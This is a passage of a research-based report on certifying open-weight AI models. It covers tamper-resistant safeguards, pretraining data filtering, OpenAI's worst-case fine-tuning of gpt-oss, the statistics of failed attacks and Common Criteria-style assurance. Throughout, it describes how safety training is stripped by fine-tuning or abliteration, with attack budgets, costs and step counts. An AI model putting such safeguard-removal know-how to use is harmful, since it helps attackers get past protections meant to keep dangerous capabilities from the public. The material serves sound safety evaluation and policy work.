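TAR's inventors had said that they were defending only against fine-tuning. The results of Kuo and colleagues are consistent with that claim but show how little it covers. A certificate could truthfully report resistance to fine-tuning for a model that anyone could abliterate. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, makes the same objection. People who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal calculations, often at much lower cost than retraining it.

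Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken a model's safety, including deleting some of its weights, merging it with another model, storing its numbers less precisely and training a new model to imitate it. They write that nobody has yet studied these as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant safeguards.

### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

Kuo and colleagues think simple attacks work because the defences leave harmful knowledge in the model. The more radical alternative is never to teach the model that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried this by training models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

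The researchers first had a program search every training document for a list of terms associated with dangerous biology. Most documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. The researchers ran the rest through a small AI model to choose which to discard. In a stricter version, they discarded every document the word search had caught, about 8% of the total in the main stage of training. Even with the AI model, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

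The filtered models did no better than chance on the biology exam with hidden options, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on roughly 300 million tokens, or fragments of words, of scientific text related to biological threats. This took about 10,000 steps and 17 hours on two powerful Nvidia processors. The filtered models resisted the attack substantially, and lasted more than ten times as long as models with defences the team added after training.

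Organisations often fine-tune open models on their own documents. O'Brien and colleagues imitated this by training models on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. This quickly disabled circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material, so a company could remove such a safeguard without intending to or noticing. The filtered models still lacked the harmful knowledge after this training, which makes sense because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

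A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers showed it the summary of a scientific paper and asked a question that the summary answered, it did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so they combined it with filtering. An attacker could still defeat the combination, and every other defence they tested, by fine-tuning the model and supplying the text.

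O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper can also read it without the model's help. This is a fair point about a simple question with a published answer, but it is less convincing for a novice who has a hundred papers and doesn't know which matter or how to combine them. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web better than non-experts, and that nobody, to their knowledge, has directly tested whether large models with and without expertise differ in the same way. If the models do, filtering would still hinder an attacker with access to a good library.

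Filtering has also worked only for some dangers. According to Casper and colleagues, it can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field fairly durably, but it does little to reduce general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Filtering out hacking knowledge may be difficult because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Casper and colleagues also report that one attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. A developer who finds a gap in the filter at the end of training may have to retrain the whole model.

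The result may also not hold for a leading model. O'Brien and colleagues did not try to make their models match even the best ones of the same size, and they stopped training the unfiltered version when it could answer half the public biology questions. A much larger model might learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, or work out some of the missing facts from harmless ones.

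The UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, nevertheless rates careful selection of training data as one of the two most important techniques for open models in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. The other is a full-access audit, in which testers have the weights and can fine-tune them. By contrast, the institute says an attacker can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes with dozens of examples. Its ratings are not an independent endorsement of filtering, because they are the best guesses of its researchers, some of whom helped to write *Deep Ignorance*. The institute's low opinion of defences added after training has more support, since Hossain and colleagues and Zloczower and colleagues later found much the same.

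### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove the model's safeguards. The company fine-tuned the model to make it as harmful as it could in two areas: biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. It kept these versions private and measured what they could do.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, the level at which the company's safety rules call for stronger protections. OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach that level. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that these versions also performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year.

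The company also asked whether the release would give the public significantly more biological capability. It found that on most of its evaluations, another open model already scored about as well. This comparison is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of a single release, but it would be a poor rule for all releases, because each developer could point to the previous model while small advances added up to a large one.

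This kind of test is useful because its result doesn't depend on a safeguard. If a model remains harmless after a serious effort to make it dangerous, it matters much less that people can remove its refusals through abliteration. The developer is also well equipped to run the test. OpenAI used its own training systems, which it calls "field-leading", and most criminals have nothing comparable.

Still, OpenAI was judging its own product, and its test could only estimate the worst case. Someone may later find better training data or a method that OpenAI didn't know in 2025. The approach also doesn't help a developer whose model fails. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss had reached High capability, OpenAI would have needed a safeguard that survives tampering before it could release the weights with confidence.

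Few developers had published such tests. In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no sign in public documents that the makers of open models were thoroughly checking what their models could do without safeguards. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that gpt-oss was the only leading open model they knew of whose developer had reported pre-release tests with harmful fine-tuning. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them, but outsiders cannot credit them for it. The UK AI Security Institute considers worst-case tests with harmful fine-tuning a crucial step before any open release.

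### The attacker chooses the budget last

The developer of an open model has to choose a defence before publishing the weights. The attacker can then study those weights, read the papers that explain the defence, and decide how long to train and with what data. Zloczower and colleagues stress that training the defence for longer does not solve this, since the attacker can train for longer too. A defence has to work against budgets larger than the one its designers used to build and test it. Only the developer of a closed model can change the defence after release, as Anthropic did when it gave Fable 5 a new classifier.

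In a 2019 guideline that Zloczower and colleagues cite, Nicholas Carlini and others advise testers to check whether an attack on an AI model becomes more successful when they double its length. If it does, the original attack was too short to be a good test. They also observe that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 rounds of an attack but not 1,000.

The size of an attack depends on how many examples each step uses as well as on the number of steps. One of the attacks on TAR that Qi and colleagues reran had 1,000 steps of 64 examples each, or 64,000 examples in all. The attacks by Zloczower and colleagues had more than three times as many steps but used only 8 examples in each, or 27,000 in all. Comparing two defences by the number of steps they survived could easily rank them wrongly.

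The money and time an attack takes are closer to what matters, and both are often small. Casper and colleagues observe that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attack on the filtered models took 17 hours, but an individual could probably afford to rent two processors for a day. Collecting suitable training data might be harder. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of scientific papers, and it is unclear how hard it would be for an attacker to assemble the data for a real weapon.

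A safeguard can only be expected to withstand attacks up to a certain size. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who would use a significant fraction of the computing power that went into the original model, because such people could train their own model without safeguards. But tests have used far less computing power than that. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens and attacked it with about 300 million, less than a thousandth as many. Their filter may withstand attacks a hundred times larger, or it may fail soon after 300 million tokens.

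A tester can narrow this uncertainty by attacking the safeguard until it fails and then reporting how much the successful attack cost. That figure is an upper limit on the cost of breaking the safeguard, and the attack remains valid evidence for as long as the file exists. If the safeguard is still intact when the test ends, the result shows only that one particular attack was insufficient, and it becomes weaker evidence as computing gets cheaper and people invent better methods.

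## What a certificate issued once can truthfully claim

An evaluator who certifies an open model as safe could be making any of three claims. The first is a resistance claim, that the model's safeguards withstood certain attacks up to a certain budget. The second is a capability claim, that the model would be acceptable even if somebody removed all its safeguards. The third is a marginal-risk claim, that publishing the model adds little to what people can already get elsewhere. Evidence for one claim may not support another, because a model with weak safeguards may be incapable of much harm, and a dangerous model may add little risk if an equally dangerous one is already public.

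| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can fail | Who has relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance: the safeguards withstood these attacks up to this budget | Attacks on the exact file, with a record of methods and budgets | An attacker uses a method or budget outside the test | Designers of tamper-resistant safeguards, such as Tamirisa and colleagues |
| Capability: the model is acceptable without its safeguards | A determined attempt to bring out everything the model can do | Evaluators miss an ability, or people later find better ways to use the model | OpenAI, for gpt-oss-120b |
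| Marginal risk: the release adds little to what is already public | The same tests on models and other sources already available | The baseline moves, or was already too dangerous | OpenAI, for gpt-oss-120b; Anthropic, in objecting to the suspension of Fable 5 |

### What a run of failed attacks shows

A resistance claim describes the result of a test, so it misleads only when readers take it as a forecast. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only hope to make this difficult enough. A resistance claim is therefore about how much work it takes to remove the safeguards. But a buyer or regulator would usually prefer a probability, and there is a standard way to calculate one.

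Suppose evaluators attack a model 60 times with the same budget and fail every time. Let p be the chance that one such attack succeeds. If the attacks are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 4.9% for 60 failed attacks. The bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

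So a safeguard that breaks about once in every 20 attempts could still withstand 60 attempts in a row. The 95% confidence level means that evaluators who always calculated their bounds this way would set them too low at most 5% of the time.

Engineers use the same arithmetic for safety equipment. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. For equipment that acts only on demand, the table lists 300 failure-free demands for the lowest safety level and 300,000 for the highest, both at 95% confidence. By the 3/n rule, these correspond to upper bounds of 1% and 0.001% on the probability of failure per demand.

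### Why the bound does not carry over to attackers

The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the product will face in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. They add that engineers cannot use tests in one environment to predict how reliable a program will be in another.

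Attackers can choose methods they know to work, so an evaluator's success rate with randomly chosen methods is almost no guide to an attacker's chances. Suppose that ten of 1,000 possible attacks on a safeguard work. An evaluator who picks at random has a 1% chance of success each time, and 60 attempts will miss all ten working methods more than half the time. An attacker who has read a paper describing one of the ten can use it and succeed on the first attempt.

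Repeating one method is even less informative. If evaluators run the same fine-tuning attack 60 times with different random seeds, they learn how much its results vary by chance, but they have still tried only one method.

Ordinary software can fail in a similar way. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that works perfectly 65,535 times, which would look like strong evidence of reliability, and then fails on the next run because a counter overflows. They also describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without fault for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020. They conclude that statistical models of software failure often inspire misplaced confidence.

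Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, answer that leaving out some of the dates on which a program will run is "a textbook mistake" and no reason to give up statistics. They are right about dates, which a tester can list in full and sample from, but this method doesn't work for future attacks on a model because some of them haven't been invented yet.

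Evaluators should still run many attacks, but they should treat them as a search for one that works and report how hard they searched. The number of trials without a successful attack does not show how often the safeguards will fail after release.

### Three hundred attackers and one success

Suppose the evaluators did establish that each attacker has only a 1% chance of success, which is a generous assumption. If 300 people attack the model independently, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%.

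Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, for a program that processes many inputs. The formula also helps explain why aviation authorities demand such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that if a system fails catastrophically once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

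An attacker who succeeds against an open-weight model can publish the altered version, and anyone can then download it, including people who tried and failed or never tried. An aircraft failure doesn't spread to other aircraft in this way. A certifier of open weights therefore needs to know the chance that anybody succeeds, which may be far higher than the chance that a typical attacker does.

If p equals the 95% bound after n clean trials, the chance that all N attackers fail is 0.05^(N/n).

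| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on p | Chance that at least one of 300 attackers succeeds, if p is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3% |

To bring the last column down to 5%, evaluators would need about 58 clean trials for every attacker, or roughly 17,500 for 300 attackers. A large developer could perhaps run that many. If each trial took 17 hours on two processors, like the attack on the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, 34 such pairs could finish in a year, so computing power is not the main obstacle. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly write that cheaper computers allow far more testing of ordinary software than in 1990, and that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment can be trusted. For open weights, the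 main doubt is whether the attacks tested resemble those that people will later use.

The 95% figure depends on the attackers' results being independent, but real attackers read the same papers and use the same tools. If all 300 did exactly the same thing, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one success would stay at 1%. If they divided the possible methods so that no two attackers tried the same one, it could rise to 100%.

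Shared uncertainty about the safeguard also changes the answer. Suppose the safeguard is equally likely to be unbreakable or to give each attacker a 2% chance of breaking it. The average chance per attacker is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success is now about 50%. Attackers also learn from one another's failures, so each one's chance may grow over time. The 95% is therefore an illustration and should not appear on a certificate as a forecast. However the attackers' chances are related, though, the chance that at least one succeeds is no lower than the best attacker's chance.

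### Why testing alone cannot establish very high reliability

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, examined whether testing could show that flight software was reliable enough. They took a requirement of no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in about ten billion hours. One test system would have to run for more than a million years, on average, to produce a single failure, and 10,000 systems running side by side would take 114 years.

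They also considered repairing faults as testers find them and extrapolating from the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, they estimated that testers would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last fault they had to remove. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the rest take longer and longer to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer revises a prior belief as evidence arrives. If an observer with no useful prior belief has watched a program run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. Applied to attacks instead of hours, the formula gives 60/360 after 60 failed attacks, or one chance in six that the next 300 will all fail. This is less pessimistic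 than the first row of the table, which assumes the worst value of p that the bound allows, but it still gives a certifier little reassurance.

For the worst harms, a certifier would want much better odds. If 10,000 people might attack a model and society would accept a 1% chance that any of them succeeds, each person's chance of success must be no more than about one in a million. To support that claim, the certifier would need about three million trials without a successful attack, even if random sampling were possible.

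A developer might try to get around this by combining safeguards, but the benefit depends on whether they fail independently. If two safeguards each stop 99% of attackers and fail independently, only one attacker in 10,000 gets past both. Aircraft engineers hoped to make software more reliable in a similar way, by having several teams write separate versions of a program and having the aircraft follow the majority. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions that run once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per run. If the errors are independent, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

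Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are so difficult that any team is likely to get them wrong. Safeguards within one set of weights are probably no more independent, since a long fine-tuning run changes all the weights they depend on. Tests cannot establish independence at very low failure rates, because observing the rare joint failures would take as long as testing the whole system.

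More modest targets can be demonstrated. Littlewood and Strigini's 2022 letter gives the example of the main software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, which had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. Engineers eventually used statistical testing to show with high confidence that it met this target. The target could be so modest because the reactor had other protections, including a hard-wired secondary system. A modest resistance claim for an open model could likewise be useful if there were also protections outside the model, such as controls on the materials for a weapon. The certifier would then need separate evidence that those controls work.

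### What design evidence and prior knowledge can add

Besides testing an aircraft, engineers assess how its designers worked, what they changed from earlier models and which parts have a long record. Daniels and Tudor want certifiers to rely on such evidence instead of failure statistics, and point to nearly 30 years of good experience with aviation's software standard. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is impressive and that good practice belongs in a safety argument. But they note that appealing to this experience is itself a rather loose statistical argument. Anyone making it would have to show how often the standard produced the required reliability and whether compliance was the reason.

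If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer with ten harmless releases could therefore claim about a 92% chance that the eleventh will be harmless, but only if it resembles the others. A model released because it is more capable than its predecessors is unlikely to meet that condition. Developers also have no industry standard for when to release advanced models openly, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

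Researchers have looked for cautious ways to combine prior knowledge with tests. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, accept that road tests alone would require an infeasible number of miles to show that accidents are very rare. They argue that prior knowledge can help substantially if a car's design gives strong grounds to expect safety before it reaches the road. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs for which she has strong evidence, such as being 90% sure that the chance of failure is below some figure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how to find the most pessimistic prediction consistent with such partial beliefs and the test results.

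This caution can mean much more testing. In an example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that involved 43 deaths, the conservative method required 10 to 20 times as many miles of driving as the other methods. The method is also sensitive to its assumptions. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence between tests can have a significant effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that when the other evidence is weak and the tests may be linked, a long run without failures can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence. Repeated attacks on one model are likely to be linked, so a certifier should be wary of accepting a large number of them as proof of safety.

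Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that careful development and checking aim to leave no faults at all, so they support a "probability of perfection", which is slightly different from a low failure rate. Perfection here means only the absence of the kind of fault that matters. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) treats this probability as a bridge between proofs that a program is correct and estimates of how often a system will fail.

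The distinction is important for a product with an unlimited number of users. If each attacker has a 1% chance of success, the danger grows with the number of attackers. If an assessor is instead 90% sure that no attacker can succeed, the chance that nobody succeeds is at least 90%, however many people try. Nobody can have much confidence of this kind in a trained refusal, given what Casper and colleagues write about fine-tuning. But an assessor may reasonably be confident that a model lacks the ability to help with a particular harm.

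### Measuring what a model can do without its safeguards

To support a capability claim, evaluators have to make the model as dangerous as they can and compare the result with a limit they set beforehand, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Besides fine-tuning the model, they should give it software tools and reference documents and let skilled people work with it.

The evaluators can only find a lower limit on the model's ability. If the model fails a task, the task may be beyond it, or the evaluators may have used poor training data or asked in the wrong way. Such mistakes make the model look safer than it is. Evaluators can also miss an ability they never thought to test for. Casper and colleagues discuss research in which models inferred general knowledge from scattered information in their training data, and leave open whether dangerous abilities could emerge from harmless documents.

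Even a perfect measurement would apply only to the methods available at the time, so a capability claim has to allow for later improvements, including newer models that people can use alongside the old one.

Bridge builders leave a margin by designing for heavier loads than they expect. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this seldom works for software, because small changes in the input can cause sudden failures and software often has no clear equivalent of a load. For a model, the amount of fine-tuning is a partial equivalent. Evaluators can increase it tenfold and see whether the model gets closer to the limit. If its score levels off far below the limit, there is some margin for better methods, but if it is still climbing when the money runs out, there may be none. The margin is not a guarantee, since a new technique could help in a way that more training did not.

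The developer can make the claim easier to support from the start. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse a complex system rigorously only if its designers planned for that analysis. Similarly, keeping dangerous material out of the training data gives evaluators a reason to expect that the model lacks dangerous knowledge before they test it. But they would need to see what the developer removed, and Casper and colleagues note that published model descriptions often omit how much data the developer filtered out.

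A capability claim also needs a limit, even a generous one, on the attacker's budget, because someone who trains for long enough is in effect building their own model.

### Comparing a release with what is already public

Marginal risk is the additional risk from a release, compared with what people could do without it. To estimate it, evaluators need to run the same tests on the alternatives, with the same fine-tuning and tools. Comparing a carefully fine-tuned new model with an old model used as downloaded would exaggerate the difference.

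Comparing a model with those already available has two advantages. First, withholding a model achieves little if anyone can download another that is just as dangerous. Second, comparisons are easier than absolute judgements, because a flaw in the test will often affect both models and partly cancel out. For example, it is easier to show that two models give equally good answers about a pathogen than to say how good an answer must be before it endangers the public.

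Marginal-risk claims can miss a gradual rise in danger because each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose evaluators score dangerous ability from 0 to 100 and believe a model becomes unacceptable at 60. The best public model scores 40, and they regard an increase of up to 5 points as small. Five successive releases that each add 4 points would bring public models to 60, even though every marginal-risk claim was true. Evaluators could avoid this by comparing every new model with what was public on one fixed date. They would then need to decide how much total increase is acceptable, which is much the same judgement that a capability claim requires.

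A careless developer can also raise the baseline risk against which everyone else's models are compared. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can, with minimal evaluation, freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Once it has, later developers can truthfully claim that their models add little risk. That may be a good reason not to punish them, but it doesn't make their models acceptable.

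Releasing a model's weights gives attackers extra months with it, even if others soon publish something equivalent, as some developers may argue they will. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Defenders might have used those months to prepare. If no one else would have published an equivalent, the release has created a danger that would not otherwise exist.

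A certificate should also compare an open model with things that nobody can withdraw. A closed model may have the same abilities today, but its developer can ban a user or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so an open model that only matches it may still add a good deal of risk. How easily people can run a model matters too. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. If a new model can do on a laptop what previously took a room full of processors, many more people gain that ability, even if the model's test scores are no higher.

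### Whether "certified safe" is ever justified

There is a strong case that no certifier should ever call public weights safe. Attackers can keep trying new methods, everyone can use the result once one attacker succeeds, and nobody can recall the copies. Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, because models' abilities are advancing rapidly. Zloczower and colleagues conclude from their experiments that users should not yet rely on current defences against harmful fine-tuning as durable protection. These arguments seem decisive for a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards.

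They are much weaker against a model that has little ability. *Certified Safe* gives the example of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model that scored 32.4% on a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. It is hard to believe that this model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Removing its refusals could not change that, because refusals were never what prevented it. An attacker could fine-tune it on expert material, but he would first have to find that material, and the model would still reason badly about it. Every other attacker would face the same lack of ability, however many there were. A certifier could reasonably be very confident in a capability claim about this model, and the claim would be useful to someone who wanted to publish or host it.

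Even in this example, the certifier has to name the harm she assessed rather than just call the model "safe", because a model that is useless for one harm may be good at another. An image model that offenders use to make abusive pictures of children might know nothing about pathogens, and a weak text model can still write spam. A claim about fraud needs separate evidence from a claim about biological weapons.

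GPT-2 XL is also an easy case. As models approach the limit, the margin for later improvements shrinks, and at some point the certifier can no longer honestly make the claim. Size is only a rough guide to how close a model is to the limit. *Certified Safe* warns that some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, so evaluators cannot assume that a model twice the size of a harmless one is also harmless. Amodei would exempt less capable models from mandatory testing, which may be a sensible way to spare small developers the expense. But exempt models are only presumed to be too weak to be dangerous, and someone would have to check this before certifying one.

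The phrase "certified safe" is therefore never justified, but rejecting all certification would be too sweeping. An evaluator can truthfully certify that a weak model gives no significant help with a named harm, even after fine-tuning on a generous budget. She cannot certify this for a model that becomes dangerous when someone removes its safeguards. For that model, she can report which attacks failed and what was already public, but neither would justify calling the release safe.

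## How a certificate should state what remains uncertain

An evaluator who certifies that a weak open model cannot help with a named harm may be wrong, and if she is, nobody can correct the copies already downloaded. The certificate should therefore show where the evidence could mislead, precisely enough for a buyer, hosting site or regulator to act on it. Certifiers of security chips have done something similar since the 1990s, stating how capable an attacker the chip should withstand and promising nothing beyond that.

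### Four kinds of uncertainty

Suppose evaluators fine-tune a model and then give it an exam on dangerous biology. It answers 170 of 500 questions correctly, or 34%. With another 500 questions of the same sort, it would have scored slightly higher or lower. This is sampling error, which a certificate can state as a number. The usual 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. Here the interval is 30% to 38%, and four times as many questions would halve its width.

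Sampling error can matter even in careful work. Hossain and colleagues measured general ability with 560 questions, so a score of 45% has a margin of error of about four points. They excluded any attack that lowered a model's score by more than a tenth, which is 4.5 points from a starting score of 45%. Using the same questions before and after the attack reduces the error, but chance could still put an attack near the limit on the wrong side of it.

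Measurement error occurs when a test misses ability that the model has, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't reduce this error. For example, the TAR model scored about 18% on the general exam, compared with about 45% for the same model without the defence. Hossain and colleagues traced 8 points of that gap to answers in the wrong format. In an exam on dangerous biology, the same problem would lead the certifier to underestimate what the model can do.

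Evaluators can quantify part of this error by comparing tests. Hossain and colleagues found that when an attack raised a model's StrongREJECT score, its scores on three other safety tests tended to rise too, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The choice of test therefore matters. But comparing tests cannot reveal an ability that all of them miss, so the certificate has to describe that possibility in words.

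Untested attacks are methods that the evaluators knew about but left out, perhaps because they ran out of money. No test result gives the probability that such a method would work, so the certificate can only name it and explain the omission. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), a manual for evaluating IT products, distinguishes potential vulnerabilities, which the evaluator knows how to attack, from areas of concern, which only look prone to error, and the certificate should list both.

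Since nobody can list attacks that have not been invented yet, the certificate can give the date on which the evaluators stopped looking for new methods and describe developments that would threaten the claim, such as a much cheaper way to train models. Experts can also estimate how likely the claim is to fail, but the certificate should label their estimate as opinion and keep it separate from intervals calculated from test results.

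### How Common Criteria rates resistance

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products such as passport chips and payment terminals. The manufacturer writes a "security target" stating what the product should protect, against which threats and under what conditions. An independent laboratory tests the product against this document, and a certification body reviews the work and issues the certificate. The laboratory estimates how capable an attacker would have to be to defeat the product, rather than trying to establish that it is secure against everyone.

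Evaluators call this the attack potential. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency that ENISA updated in 2025, lists the factors that determine it:

- the time the attack takes
- the attacker's expertise
- the attacker's knowledge of the product
- access to samples of the product
- equipment

Evaluators give points for each factor and add them up, so an attack that takes experts months and needs special instruments scores far higher than one that an amateur can finish in a day. The more attack potential a product can withstand, the higher its level, from 1 to 5. According to *CEM:2022*, evaluators at levels 1 and 2 need to know only the flaws that appear in security bulletins and mailing lists, while those at levels 3 to 5 must also search conference papers and university theses.

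The European Union has its own version, called EUCC, which has applied since February 2025. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482*, products at levels 1 and 2 receive a certificate of "substantial" assurance, and those at levels 3 to 5 receive "high". A certificate is valid for at most five years unless a national authority approves a longer period. If the threats change while the product stays the same, the holder can ask for a reassessment. The certification body then confirms, replaces or withdraws the certificate.

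In July 2026, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI certified a security chip from STMicroelectronics at level 5 for five years. *Certification report EUCC-3090-2026-68* (2026) opens by warning that certification is not an endorsement and does not guarantee that the chip is "entirely free from exploitable vulnerabilities". The report discloses that analysts found some of the chip's cryptography departed from French and European guidelines, and adds that the evaluator found no exploitable vulnerability "at the targeted attacker level". This is a good way to report a weakness because readers learn that it exists and how strong an attacker the evaluator considered.

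Since a December 2025 amendment, certifiers must also describe any threats relevant to potential users that the product does not counter. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), the wording should be clear enough for users to make informed decisions, and the certifier may mention shortcomings found during the evaluation.

### How far the scale fits fine-tuning attacks

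Two of the five factors barely distinguish one open model from another, because every attacker has the weights and can make as many free copies as they want.

| Factor | Attack on a security chip | Fine-tuning attack on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Time | May take months | Minutes against many safeguards; 17 hours in the attack on the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues |
| Expertise | Often specialists in hardware | Often just enough skill to run published software |
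| Knowledge of the product | The manufacturer can keep parts of the design secret | The weights are public, and often so is a paper that explains the defence |
| Access | The attacker must obtain samples and may destroy some | Unlimited free copies |
| Equipment | May include laboratory instruments | Processors that anyone can rent |

Training data and the number of attempts are missing from the scale, although both affect how hard a fine-tuning attack is.

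Smart card evaluators rate the work of devising an attack separately from the work of repeating it. This distinction is also useful for open weights, because once somebody publishes an altered model, repeating the attack only requires downloading a file. The certificate should therefore report how much work the first successful attack takes.

The larger difficulty is that Common Criteria relies on keeping attackers away from a product's inner workings. *CEM:2022* warns that someone who can modify the security functions may endanger all of them, unless other measures prevent physical access. Nothing comparable protects open weights, and fine-tuning is this kind of modification. Holders of EUCC certificates must also ensure that the products they sell as certified are "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated. A developer can ensure this for its own upload, but not for versions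 that other people publish.

Stating the attacker's level is still worthwhile because a defence can work at one level and fail at another. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, to withstand a weak attack of at most 64 training steps in which 2% of the data was harmful. On one model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, it reduced harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, harmfulness reached at least 0.82 in every configuration they tried. A certificate stating that the model "resists fine-tuning" would therefore be accurate only if it specified the weak attack.

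A certifier of open weights should therefore drop the points and describe the budget itself: how much money, time, skill and data the evaluators had, and how many attempts they made. This also helps when a certificate covers what a model can do without its safeguards, because readers can see how hard the evaluators tried to make the model dangerous.

### Recording doubts in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author breaks the main claim into smaller claims until each rests on something a reader can check. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied an existing method, Assurance 2.0, to an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument's two main parts were that the model would not significantly help people who use conventional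 cyberattacks, even without its safeguards, and that it posed no risk of new kinds of attack.

The method requires people to look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. For an exam on dangerous biology, one defeater is that the model did badly because the evaluators trained it on poor data. They could repeat the test with better data or leave the defeater in the safety case as an open doubt. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company join the search, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

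They also tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in the whole argument. For 95% confidence in a small fragment with seven components, all of which had to be true, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%, and multiplying the confidences gives a similar result, since 0.993^7 is about 95%. With 50 components, each would need about 99.9%.

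Barrett and colleagues suspect that developers would find such confidence very hard to reach, especially where it depends on future events. They caution that the fragment was a simple chain of independent claims, and that an argument might justify more confidence if several lines of evidence supported the same claim. This seems right, though for an AI model those lines may share a weakness. For example, two biology exams could both fail to test the same practical skill.

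Confidence in an argument is different from a probability stated within it. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine tomorrow and has been right 19 times out of 20. That 95% success rate measures how far to trust the forecaster and is not part of the forecast itself.

When a certificate claims a very small probability, it should give more space to doubts about the argument than to the decimal places in the claim. Suppose a developer claims that the chance of serious misuse is at most 1%, and a reader is 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the chance of misuse could be as high as 100%, so the overall chance could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Reducing the developer's 1% to one in a million would lower that upper limit only to about 5%.

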